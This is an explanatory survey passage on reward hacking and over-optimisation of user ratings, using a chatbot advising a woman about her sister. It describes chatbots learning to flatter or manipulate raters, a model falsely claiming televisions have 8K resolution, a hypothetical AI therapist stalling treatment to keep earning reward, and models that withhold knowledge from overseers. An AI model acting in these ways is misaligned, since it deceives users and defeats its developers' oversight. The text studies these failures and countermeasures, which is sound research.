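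The theorem describes the end result of optimisation and does not predict when the harm begins. A clumsy chatbot can become both more comforting and more honest, because it hasn't yet reached the point where more of one means less of the other. The paper's model of a recommender system shows the same pattern. The model has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, variety of content and community well-being. When the system optimises revenue and engagement quality, total value first rises and then falls below its starting point. The same eventually happens with every other pair.

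### When the system can influence the person it measures

The woman reports her own inner state, and the chatbot's words can change both the state and her report of it. If the chatbot has talked her into giving a higher rating, a second survey question may not reveal this, because she answers that one too. A heating system that blows warm air on its own thermometer is easier to check, because someone can put a second thermometer across the room.

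Her report can improve without her state improving. Suppose a reply has ten sentences. Each sentence that helps her understand the quarrel adds 1 to her understanding and 1 to her rating, while each flattering sentence adds 2 to her rating and nothing to her understanding. A reply with five of each gets a rating of 15 and adds 5 to her understanding. A reply with ten flattering sentences gets a rating of 20 and adds nothing to her understanding. The company sees only the rating rise from 15 to 20. This closely resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's case of the teacher who changes the grades, except that here the chatbot gets the student to change them.

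The state can also improve but lose what made it worth having. If the chatbot tells the woman that her sister has surely forgiven her, she may feel real relief and report it accurately, but the chatbot has produced the relief without the forgiveness. Better measurement would expose inflated ratings but not this false comfort. A hedonist would object to it only if the relief did not last.

The chatbot does not need to intend any of this. Training makes whatever earned high ratings more common, including sentences that make the rater more lenient. The company cannot simply forbid influence, because good advice also changes what she thinks and feels. To distinguish good advice from flattery, the company has to return to the dispute over preferences that change.

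### Feedback that rewards the means

Ratings can mislead a system even if nobody manipulates the rater. When the woman approves a draft message to her sister, she may like the draft itself, or she may expect it to bring peace. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that a system that confuses these reasons can do as badly as possible.

A common way to learn rewards is to have people compare two short stretches of behaviour, on the assumption that they judge only what happened in each. But people also consider what is likely to happen next, and the algorithm credits any later benefit they expect to the state in which the stretch ended. When the stretches are single steps, Marklund and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the learned reward equals the expected later benefit, apart from a constant. The people in this model predict the future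 correctly, so the error comes from how the algorithm interprets their judgments.

The paper's main example has three states, which for the sisters could be ordinary life, worth 0 a day, a painful conversation, worth −1, and a reconciliation, worth 100. Suppose that after a reconciliation, ordinary life lasts 1,000 days on average before there is anything new to talk through. A chatbot that helps the sisters through each quarrel then earns 99 points every 1,002 days, or about 0.1 a day. Now suppose the learned reward gives the painful conversation 5 points because it leads to reconciliation. Prolonging the conversation earns 5 points a day, while helping the sisters finish it each time still averages about 0.1. The chatbot therefore scores highest by never letting the conversation end, which leaves the sisters with −1 a day, the worst possible average.

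A small mistake is enough to cause this. Here the conversation was given only a twentieth of the reconciliation's value. Marklund and colleagues identify two features that make a situation vulnerable: the best states are hard to return to often, and some unpleasant but promising state is easy to remain in.

Therapy could have both features. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder often get better through exposure therapy, in which a patient delays washing his hands for perhaps a minute at first, then for longer and longer. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist whose reward comes from comparisons of transcripts. It learns that short delays are good, since therapists use them on the way to a cure. A cured patient stops coming and brings no more reward, so the system may repeat the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

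The therapist is hypothetical, but the paper cites a real case in a video game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to pass a ladder to reach a key and finish the level. An agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained on a learned reward in 2018 climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The therapist's provider would probably notice and fix the fault, but Marklund and colleagues warn that the system might then pursue another intermediate step. Their theorem about small mistakes covers only the three-state example, and they have not measured how often learned rewards for chatbots have this flaw. Stalling also brings less reward to a chatbot whose training scores each reply separately than to one that developers train over months of use.

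Keeney advised people to leave means out of the final evaluation, but raters cannot easily do that when they judge a draft before anyone has sent it, because they have to predict its effects. Hindsight feedback would let them judge the draft after seeing those effects.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

Measuring over-optimisation requires knowing the true value of each reply, which nobody can observe. Gao, Schulman and Hilton therefore used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, then optimised replies against the proxies. The gold score at first rose roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the original chatbot, then levelled off and fell.

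For reinforcement learning, the relationship they found has the form

R(d) = d(α − β ln d),

where R is the gain in gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence, and α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gain is largest at d = e^(α/β − 1) and is back to zero at d = e^(α/β), which is about 2.7 times as far. The company would therefore lose everything it had gained if it went 2.7 times as far as it should have.

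This decline is puzzling because independent, light-tailed errors should not cause one, and the reward models Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They think the errors in Gao's experiments were probably not independent of value. Replies that exploit a flaw in the reward model may tend to be bad, as when a chatbot learns to repeat itself because repetition scores well.

Some newer methods train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that the same formula fits these methods well when GPT-4 judges the results. Correcting for length, which such training tends to exaggerate, did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

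Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimisation a given amount of feedback can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and their proxies had between 0.6 billion and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new requests, they had a proxy pick the reply it scored highest from up to 8,192 and recorded the gold model's score for that reply.

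In theory and in their experiments, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the company allows. When a program picks the best of N replies, the standard formula is K = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which gives 1.4 for ten replies and 8.0 for 8,192. If K is much smaller than ln M, the company wastes some of what its feedback could tell it. If K is much larger, it starts to optimise the proxy's mistakes.

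Because of the logarithm, additional feedback increases the gain only slowly. If the gain were proportional to √ln M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only about 40 per cent. The exact form of the curve is less certain. For the smallest proxy, √ln M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in the peak gain and ln M explained 99.0 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Growth in proportion to M or √M fitted much worse in every test. The general pattern also held when the researchers added random noise to the gold model's choices, which changed about a third of the labels.

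None of these experiments tests whether replies can influence the evaluator. The gold model stays fixed while the proxies and the replies change, so no reply can alter how it scores. Gao and colleagues did not expect their results to include adversarial effects, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that their laws might not hold for stronger models. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to later work. A company that used these curves to decide how hard to optimise for the woman's thumbs-ups would have to assume that her judgment stays as it was when training began.

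### Proxy failure and value capture

Proxies also fail outside computing. In *Dead Rats, Dopamine, Performance Metrics, and Peacock Tails* (2023), Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell and colleagues argue that whenever a regulator uses a proxy to steer agents towards a goal, the agents' efforts to do well on the proxy risk making it a worse guide to the goal. When the colonial government in Hanoi paid for rats' tails, people cut off the tails and let the rats live to breed. Addictive drugs trigger the brain's signals of value without supplying anything the body needs. A peacock's tail may have begun as a sign of health, but peahens' preference for showy tails can make it more elaborate than is useful for survival.

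*Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that such proxies also leave out results that arrive later. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before accepting it, but nobody knows yet. Competition for publications also gives researchers a reason to aim for whatever journals reward. *The sterile society* adds that living systems use simple indicators because pursuing a complex goal directly would often take too much computation and energy.

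The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses the term "value capture" for one way the goal itself can change. Someone with rich or still developing values enters a setting that offers a simplified, usually numerical version of them, and she starts to reason with that version instead. A man who buys a step counter to get healthier may end up caring about his step count and walking on an injured foot to raise it.

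Suppose the chatbot app gives the woman a "harmony score" for every day without an argument. If she avoids her sister to keep the score up but is unhappy about the distance between them, the proxy has failed, and she can still complain that it doesn't measure what she wanted. If she comes to think that harmony just means not arguing, she will agree with the score, but only because her goal has changed to match it. The same can happen to the company's engineers, who may begin by treating thumbs-ups as rough evidence of good advice and, after two years of weekly charts, mean thumbs-ups when they talk about quality.

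The company could detect proxy failure by comparing thumbs-ups with a new measure, such as what both sisters report two years later. Value capture is harder to detect this way, because the people answering may already have adopted the old measure as their own standard. The company would have to compare their answers with what they said they wanted before they used the app, or with the views of people who never used it.

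Both accounts have difficulties. Anyone who calls a peacock's tail a failure has to decide what its goal was, because evolution has no intentions. Value capture can be hard to distinguish from learning. Someone with only a vague wish to get along with her family might find a simple daily target helpful and later endorse it for good reasons. *Building less-flawed metrics* lists confusion about the goal as a separate cause of bad metrics, and someone whose wish is that vague has no settled value for a number to replace. Nguyen's concern is most convincing when the person using the score could have said beforehand what it would leave out.

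### When a proxy holds up

Thumbs-ups are a reasonable way for the company to choose between five greetings that its staff wrote. The greetings are ordinary messages that weren't designed to win ratings, and there are only five chances for one to score well by luck. Thumbs-ups become less reliable as the number of candidates grows, as there is more freedom to create new kinds of reply, and as the chatbot becomes more able to influence the person who judges it.

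Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reach a similar conclusion about far more powerful systems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes brings about a catastrophe, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe. Limiting the system's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and produces valuable results. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), they distinguish catastrophes from merely disappointing results by comparing them with what would have happened without an AI system and with a course of events unrelated to what people want, which is typically far worse. In their examples, a catastrophic system undoes benefits that people's past efforts had produced. A chatbot that gives the woman mediocre advice has disappointed her,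 while one that led millions of families to lose habits of reconciliation built up over generations would come closer to a catastrophe.

An incomplete proxy can also work if the designer keeps changing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a system can improve matters for a while if it doesn't waste resources and its proxy contains the attributes that currently matter most. In the example with comfort (a) and honesty (b), a small increase in comfort adds value at a rate of 1/a, and a small increase in honesty at a rate of 1/b. When a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, comfort adds 10 per unit and honesty about 1.1, so the designer should score comfort alone. At a = 0.5 the rates are equal, and the designer should stop doing so. The designer can also prevent the system from changing whatever the proxy omits, but must first know what that is.

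To know when to stop, she has to see how honest the replies have become. Similarly, the researchers could find the peak in Gao's curves because they had the gold score. A reader can check a reply for honesty, and the sister can report whether she has been called. But if the omitted attribute is the woman's understanding of her part in the quarrel, the company again has to ask the woman, who by then has been talking to the chatbot for months.

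## Building an objective from imperfect proxies

Every measure available to the company can fail, but the company still has to train its chatbot on something. As one precaution, it can combine several measures, so a reply that exploits one may score badly on another.

### Several proxies at once

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) proposes a procedure for people who are not experts in reinforcement learning. The designer first asks why each aim matters, a question taken from Keeney, and repeats it until only fundamental objectives remain. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic matters because it saves time, and driving smoothly matters because it keeps passengers comfortable. The designer then finds at least one measurable "outcome variable" for each objective, such as trip time in seconds, or peak acceleration as a proxy for collisions.

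If an objective has no measurable proxy, Shi and Knox advise splitting it into more concrete parts. If a proxy is not observable during training, the designer can use one of its causes instead. If a system could game a proxy, she can add others, so that gaming them all would require roughly the behaviour she wants.

This usually produces more variables than anyone wants to measure, so the designer next looks for the cheapest adequate set. The designer draws an arrow from each cause to its effects. A set of measurements "covers" a variable if it includes that variable, or if the variable has causes in the graph and the set covers all of them. For the chatbot, the graph might look like this, with invented costs.

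| Variable | Direct causes in the graph | Cost of measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Frankness of the reply about her part in the quarrel | None | 2 |
| Warmth of the reply | None | 1 |
| Her understanding of the quarrel | Frankness, warmth | 5 |
| Whether she calls her sister | Her understanding | 4 |
| Her sister's willingness to make up | None | 8 |
| Peace between them after two years | The call, her sister's willingness | 20 |

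Suppose the designer wants to cover understanding and peace. Measuring both directly costs 25. Measuring the call and the sister's willingness costs 12 but covers only peace. Measuring understanding and willingness costs 13 and covers both, because understanding covers the call. The cheapest set that covers both is frankness, warmth and willingness, at 11.

Shi and Knox prove that a set is adequate exactly when it blocks every path from a variable without causes to a variable the designer wants to cover. Finding the cheapest adequate set is therefore a minimum-cut problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly, even for large graphs.

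In the example, though, the cheapest set no longer includes anything about the woman. What the chatbot writes doesn't affect her sister's willingness, so the chatbot can raise its score only by being franker or warmer. The designer moved from means to ends in the first step but returned to means in the second.

Measuring causes instead of their effect is safe if a reply can affect the woman's understanding only through frankness and warmth, and if the designer knows how those two qualities combine to produce it. Other influences, such as how tired she is, then add noise that the chatbot can't exploit. The first condition resembles the surrogacy assumption behind surrogate indices and is just as hard to check.

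The graph doesn't show how causes combine. Suppose understanding equals frankness times warmth, because a frank but cold reply puts the woman off and a warm but evasive one teaches her nothing. A reply that scores 5 on both gives her 25 units of understanding, while one that scores 10 on frankness and 0 on warmth gives her none. Shi and Knox add the terms together with fixed weights. With equal weights, the two replies tie. With any other weights, a reply that scores 10 on the more heavily weighted trait and 0 on the other beats the balanced one. The designer could add the product as a separate term, but would have to know that the product matters.

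Causal Goodhart can also break a link in the graph during training. For example, if a program detects frankness by looking for phrases such as "to be honest", the chatbot may learn to add them. The designer therefore has a reason to keep measuring understanding in a sample of conversations, even when the graph makes that measurement redundant.

The last step is to choose the weights by asking people to compare imaginary outcomes. Suppose the score is a × frankness + (1 − a) × warmth. A counsellor prefers a reply with frankness 8 and warmth 4 to one with frankness 4 and warmth 8, so a must be above 0.5. She then chooses between a reply with frankness 6 and warmth 3 and one with frankness 5 and warmth 6. She would prefer the first only if a were above 0.75, so if she chooses the second, a lies between 0.5 and 0.75. Ten such answers narrow a to an interval of about 0.001. With n terms, the number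 of questions grows roughly as n log(n/ε), where ε is the error the designer will tolerate.

Shi and Knox point out that the answers can never contradict one another, because each question concerns something the earlier answers left open. This also makes mistakes hard to detect. If the right value of a is 0.7 and the counsellor gets the first question wrong, every later answer pushes the estimate towards 0.5 but never above it. Shi and Knox report no experiments, so nobody yet knows how often people would make such mistakes.

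Adding proxies also does not protect a value that none of them captures. Under the assumptions of the omitted-attribute theorem, a strong enough optimiser can sacrifice honesty even if the designer has scored everything else.

### Judgments made after the consequences

Ratings can also fail because people give them too early. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A model simulates what happens after a conversation, and evaluators see the simulated outcome before they give feedback.

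Let s be the state of the world after the conversation, z the user's state of mind, and EU(s, z) the utility she can expect from that point on. Evaluators who rate the conversation immediately have to rely on its foresight value,

E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from what the user believes.

With hindsight simulation, they judge outcomes that reflect its hindsight value,

E[EU(s, z)], with s drawn from a separate model of the world.

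Suppose a television has a 30 per cent chance of meeting a shopper's needs, and buying it is worth 1 if it does and −1 if it does not. The chatbot's praise convinces her that the chance is 90 per cent. The foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so she gives a high rating, but the hindsight value is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. The developer can keep the conversation out of the world model's input. The chatbot's praise then cannot change the model's prediction, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating, although the model may still be wrong about televisions.

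Liang and colleagues tested this with simulated customers who were shopping, choosing restaurants or choosing online courses. In each case there were three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot could see all the features, but the customer had to ask about them. A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and judged the conversations. For each setting, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training. They defined the customer's true utility as

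- 0 if she chooses nothing,
- −1 if her choice lacks the feature she needs,
- (price of the cheapest suitable option) / (price she paid) if it has the feature.

A customer who pays $1,500 for a television when a suitable one was available for $1,000 gets a utility of 0.67. The table shows the shopping results for one chatbot, Llama-2-7B, with ratings converted to a scale from −1 to 1. PPO and DPO are both training algorithms, but only PPO uses a separate reward model.

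| Training and feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |

A utility of −0.71 means at least 71 per cent of the customers chose something that lacked the feature they needed. As training on immediate feedback continued, ratings rose while utility fell, and the same happened with restaurants and courses. In one conversation, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three televisions had it. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed two of them did, while the one trained with hindsight said none did.

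The researchers then recruited 200 people for ten shopping scenarios and randomly assigned half to each kind of chatbot. Participants asked about features or prices, read pre-generated replies, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service, and buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

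| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the better chatbot. The study is good evidence that immediate ratings can reward false claims. However, the researchers assigned participants their requirements and could look up whether a product met them, whereas nobody can look up whether the woman was right to apologise to her sister.

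How far ahead the simulation must look depends on how much later events matter. Suppose each day's utility counts γ times as much as that of the day before. Liang and colleagues prove a bound on how much N days of hindsight can miss, which works out to γ^(N+1) times the range of possible total utility. If γ is 0.999, even two years of perfect hindsight could miss up to 48 per cent of that range.

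Inner states pose a more basic difficulty. In the formal model, utility depends on the state of the world and the user's actions, so the user's state of mind matters only through later actions. If it is good for the woman to see her own part in the quarrel, whether or not she acts on it, this utility omits that benefit.

The protection against manipulation comes from keeping the conversation out of the world model. This works for a television, because its resolution doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about it. A developer could also add the woman's understanding to the utility and simulate it, but her understanding depends on the conversation. A model without access to the conversation cannot simulate how it changed her mind, and one with access may be as susceptible to the flattering sentences as she was.

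Simulation can still expose illusions that lead to visible events. If the chatbot assures the woman that her sister has forgiven her, and the simulated sister then hangs up on her, an evaluator can mark the reply down. But if the simulated sister only pretends to forgive her, the evaluator may see a happy ending. And if the simulated woman says she feels better, her report is only a prediction of what people in her position would say.

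### Treating the objective as evidence

A designer can also build a system that treats its score as evidence of what she wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly while staying off the grass. She tests her reward function on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. Later the robot encounters lava, which she never thought to penalise.

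The robot has to infer Alice's true objective, w, from the reward function she wrote. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

P(written reward | w) ∝ exp(β × average true value of the behaviour it produces in the tests),

where the true value is measured by w, and β is how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The test maps contained no lava, so an objective that heavily penalises lava explains what Alice wrote just as well as one that ignores it. The robot can therefore be fairly sure about grass while remaining unsure about lava.

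This uncertainty helps only if the robot plans cautiously. Suppose a short route is worth 10 plus the unknown value of crossing one patch of lava, and a long route is worth 8. If the lava's value is equally likely to be −20, 0 or 20, the short route is worth 10 on average, so a robot that compares averages takes it. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the long route, because the short one could be worth −10.

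In simulated tests, cautious robots entered lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each patch as dirt, grass or target. The literal robots did worse because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target. The cautious robots did worse because they inferred Alice's objective from behaviour planned on those labels, which made it harder to work out what she wanted and where to be unsure.

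Like the robot that encounters lava, the chatbot could face a situation its designers didn't test. Suppose the company tuned its score on ordinary quarrels, in which making peace was nearly always good, and a user then writes that her sister has hit her. The tests don't show whether the company values reconciliation in such a case. A chatbot that recognised this could ask about the user's safety before encouraging her to call her sister.

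A cautious system also avoids good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot would avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and they suggest having it ask the designer in such cases. Their method also needs a list of possible objectives that includes something close to the true one, and it assumes that designers don't make systematic mistakes, such as confusing thumbs-ups with good advice for two years.

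Doubt about the objective has a further limit when it comes to inner states. The robot could be cautious about lava because its sensors responded to lava in some way. If two replies look the same to the chatbot but leave the woman with different beliefs about her sister, that doubt cannot help it choose between them.

Developers can also represent doubt by using several reward models. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that combining them reduces reward hacking, in which a system gets high scores without doing what its designers want. If four models make independent errors with a spread of 1, their average has errors with a spread of 0.5. But if all four learned from raters who enjoy flattery, averaging will not remove their shared bias toward it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) instead lowers a reply's score when the reward model is uncertain about it. This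 should help against strange replies, but it might not catch flattery, which is familiar to the reward model.

### Optimising less

If a score becomes unreliable at the extremes, the company can stop looking for the highest-scoring reply. In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed systems called quantilizers. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces them with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

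A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as replies written by counsellors. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q. No reply can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so if the counsellors' replies do c units of harm on average, the selected replies do at most c/q on average.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has an example with three possible outputs, which could be a thoughtful reply, a bland one, and a manipulative one.

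| Reply | Probability before selection | True quality | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoughtful | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Bland | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Manipulative | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

A system that maximises the proxy always sends the manipulative reply. The next table shows what a quantilizer does.

| Share the system picks from | Chance of the manipulative reply | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
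| All replies | 2% | 0.74 |
| Top 50% | 4% | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Top 5% | 40% | 0.70 |
| Top 2% | 100% | 0.40 |

Picking from the top half works better than no selection or the strictest selection. The company could find this setting only if it knew the true quality of some replies. *Embedded Agency* raises the same problem, along with the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. It warns that tightening the selection may seem to improve performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. It also says that nothing in particular would make a quantilizer preserve its own moderation when it improves itself or builds other systems.

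Quantilizers also offer little protection against faults that are common in the trusted distribution. If 30 per cent of counsellors' replies contain some flattery and the proxy favours it, 60 per cent of the top half may be flattering. Wahi (2026) likewise argues in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that distance from the original model is not enough to judge how vulnerable a method is, because the result depends on where the scoring flaw lies.

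Later work shows how far a company can safely select if it knows how good its proxy is. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the proxy and the true value have a correlation of r under ordinary behaviour. We can measure both in standard deviations from their ordinary averages and write the proxy as

P = rV + √(1 − r²) E,

where V is the true value and E is the part of the proxy unrelated to it. Let χ² measure how far the selected replies' distribution differs from the ordinary one. Selection can raise the average of E by at most √χ², so the gain in true value is at least

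[gain in P − √(1 − r²) × √χ²] / r.

For a quantilizer, χ² = 1/q − 1. Suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy follows a bell curve. Choosing from the top half raises the proxy by 0.80 and gives χ² = 1, so the true gain is at least (0.80 − 0.60)/0.8 = 0.25. Choosing from the top tenth raises the proxy by about 1.75 but gives χ² = 9. The formula then subtracts 1.80, so it no longer guarantees any gain. The replies may still be better, because the guarantee is calculated for the worst possible errors.

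*Correlated Proxies* applies this idea to training by penalising a system for moving away from its ordinary behaviour. The penalised systems achieved better true rewards in every simulated environment tested. The follow-up *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains that the penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. For best-of-N selection and similar methods, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the true reward inevitably rises and then falls in a broad class of cases, and offers an algorithm for choosing how hard to select.

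For the advice chatbot, r would be the correlation between thumbs-ups and real benefit among ordinary replies. The company cannot calculate r from thumbs-ups alone. It would have to follow some women for long enough, and ask them good enough questions, to estimate how much each reply helped. The resulting estimate of r would apply only to replies like those the women had received.

### Asking the model what it knows

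The chatbot may have detected things its evaluators missed. After a year of conversations, its internal calculations may indicate that the woman has misread her sister, even though its replies agree with her. Researchers call the problem of extracting such information from a model "eliciting latent knowledge."

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the main difficulty, which Paul Christiano and colleagues identified in 2021. Suppose the company trains the chatbot to report whether the woman understands her part in the quarrel, and counsellors check its answers by reading the transcripts. The chatbot might become a "direct translator", which reports what its internal state represents, or a "human simulator", which reports what a counsellor would conclude. Both give the same answer whenever the counsellor is right, so training favours neither in those cases. When the transcript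 has misled the counsellor, training rewards the human simulator.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a model under evaluators of varying quality and telling it how good each evaluator is. After training, developers would ask the model to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. This would work only if the model extrapolates correctly to an evaluator it never had in training.

Other researchers use small programs called probes to read a model's internal activity. Earlier work, described in *Split Personality Training* (2026), found that simple probes could recover correct answers even when a model's output was wrong. *Split Personality Training* instead trains a second persona inside the model to report on the model's knowledge.

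Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, adapts a forensic test in which an examiner mentions the true detail of a crime to a suspect among plausible decoys and looks for a stronger reaction to it. Dingeto's probe identifies which of several candidate answers a model recognises as correct. Across eight models, it found the recognised answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87, compared with 0.28 to 0.40 for questions the models could not answer and 0.25 for chance. Recognition stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, and fell when researchers had removed the knowledge.

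These results show that probes can sometimes find a fact that a model does not state. They are weaker evidence about models that resist extraction, which are also harder to study. Finke and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that existing test models fall short. They want test models that withhold an answer only when they think the overseer doesn't know it, resist attempts to extract it, and still have the knowledge. They trained models to withhold solutions on a task of finding security flaws, and the strongest one resisted extraction much better than earlier test models.

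*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) analyses the problem mathematically and defends a pessimistic conclusion, as its title suggests. It assumes that developers and the AI agree on which variables exist and that every question clearly refers to one of them. Without this assumption, it may be hard even to define an honest answer, which is Wentworth's pointers problem again. For example, if the chatbot represents the sister's attitude as a mixture of moods, it may have no true answer to "Has she forgiven me?"

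Even a perfectly honest chatbot could report only its estimate of the woman's mind. Dingeto could check the probe against questions with known answers, but nobody has known answers about whether a stranger has understood her quarrel. Eliciting latent knowledge would still help when the chatbot has noticed that its flattery misled the woman, but not when it has misread her.

### Principles, roles and flourishing scores

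Developers can write principles about values that no rating measures. For example, they can instruct a model to serve users' long-term interests and have a person or another model judge whether its replies do so. The judge then has to consider how the woman will fare over the next two years as well as her relief tonight. But the judge sees only the transcript, so in practice training rewards the replies that the judge expects to help.

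Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want providers to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being, and to keep the usual assistant for tasks such as coding and summarising. Users could also choose the AI's role. A "concierge" does what the user asks, a "collaborator" works through the problem with them, and a "coach" challenges them. The woman might want a concierge to draft a message to her sister and a coach to tell her whether she should send it.

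Roles specify what kind of help she wants, but developers still need to train the model to perform those roles well. Anderson and colleagues describe three kinds of training signal.

| Signal | Example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Features of single replies that psychology links to well-being | The reply invites the woman to consider her sister's point of view | Evidence that these features lead to better outcomes |
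| A model that predicts how a conversation will turn out | The predicted chance of a good outcome falls after a flattering reply | Past conversations with known outcomes |
| Comparisons of whole conversations | One ends with less regret than the other | Outcomes collected over weeks or longer |

A prediction model can turn one late result into feedback on every reply. If the predicted chance of a good outcome goes from 0.4 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, the two replies get rewards of +0.1 and −0.2. These rewards add up to −0.1, the total change, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising the prediction briefly and letting it fall. As Anderson and colleagues point out, this helps assign credit but does not determine which outcomes are good.

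Anderson and colleagues also want the system to respond to patterns across conversations. If a user asks for reassurance every night about someone's ambiguous romantic signals, each comforting reply may be reasonable, but together they can keep the user from facing the situation. The assistant could point out the pattern or ask whether the user wants a different mode. They did not build or test such a mode.

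Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose a score for well-being itself. It combines physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, using both surveys and records of behaviour. Their overall score F is a weighted sum of the six, and "Return on Flourishing" is the change in F divided by the resources spent. For an AI system's objective, they suggest

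R = αΠ + βF,

where Π is profit or another conventional goal, and α and β are weights. They expect β to approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods more abundant.

A weighted sum lets a gain in one term offset a loss in another. Suppose the chatbot raises emotional well-being by 9 and lowers relational well-being by 6, with equal weights and no other changes. F rises by 3/6 = 0.5, although users have grown apart from their families. If α and β are both 0.5, extra profit worth 10 also outweighs a loss of 8 in F.

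Ruan and colleagues therefore reject maximising only the total. They want an organisation to expand the use of a system only if no important dimension falls below an agreed minimum and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under other reasonable weights, and no feasible alternative should do better. A benchmark they describe uses a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. Scores of 90 and 10 have an ordinary average of 50 but a geometric mean of 30.

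These safeguards limit trade-offs between the things people measure, but they don't make the measurements reliable. Ruan and colleagues want behavioural indicators because surveys are slow and costly, but acknowledge that these indicators can be ambiguous. For example, more people may use support services because they are worse off or because help has become easier to get. The researchers have not calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and they describe it as a decision aid rather than a ready-made reward function.

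### The charge of paternalism

A company that trains a chatbot for well-being has to decide what is good for the woman, and its choice may conflict with what she asks for. This is paternalism if the company overrides her wishes for her own good. Critics worry that such a chatbot will moralise and impose values its users don't share. Its advice may also backfire, since people who feel pushed often resist.

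Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose the mode, get a brief reason whenever the assistant pushes back, and be able to overrule it or switch it off. A coach that reminds the woman she said she wanted her sister back is helping her pursue her own goal, while one that decides she ought to value family more is replacing her goal with its maker's. This distinction answers much of the charge, but it relies on her stated goals, which the chatbot may have influenced in earlier conversations.

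Another reply is that the company cannot avoid taking a position. If it trains for immediate approval, it has already decided that a user's reaction at the end of a conversation matters more than what she thinks a month later. So the usual assistant is not neutral, but that doesn't justify every alternative. A user can at least tell when a reply has pleased her, but she will find it harder to contradict a company that claims to know her long-term interests.

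Letting users choose also has limits as a safeguard. The woman may switch off the coach at two in the morning, just when she needs it, but if the company prevents this, it is holding her to a decision she no longer endorses. The man who talks to a chatbot every night instead of seeing friends may never choose a coach. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer users who are formally free to choose, and they want auditors to examine these too.

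Measuring long-term well-being can be intrusive, because the company has to ask users about their lives weeks later. Anderson and colleagues want these follow-ups to be voluntary and to collect as little as possible. That protects privacy, but the people who answer may differ from those who do not.

Some pushback protects someone other than the user, so it isn't paternalistic. If the woman asks for a message that would humiliate her sister, the chatbot can object for the sister's sake without claiming to know what is good for the woman. The sister hasn't opted in to any mode, and she can't rate the message she receives.

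## Checking a deployed system for approval without benefit

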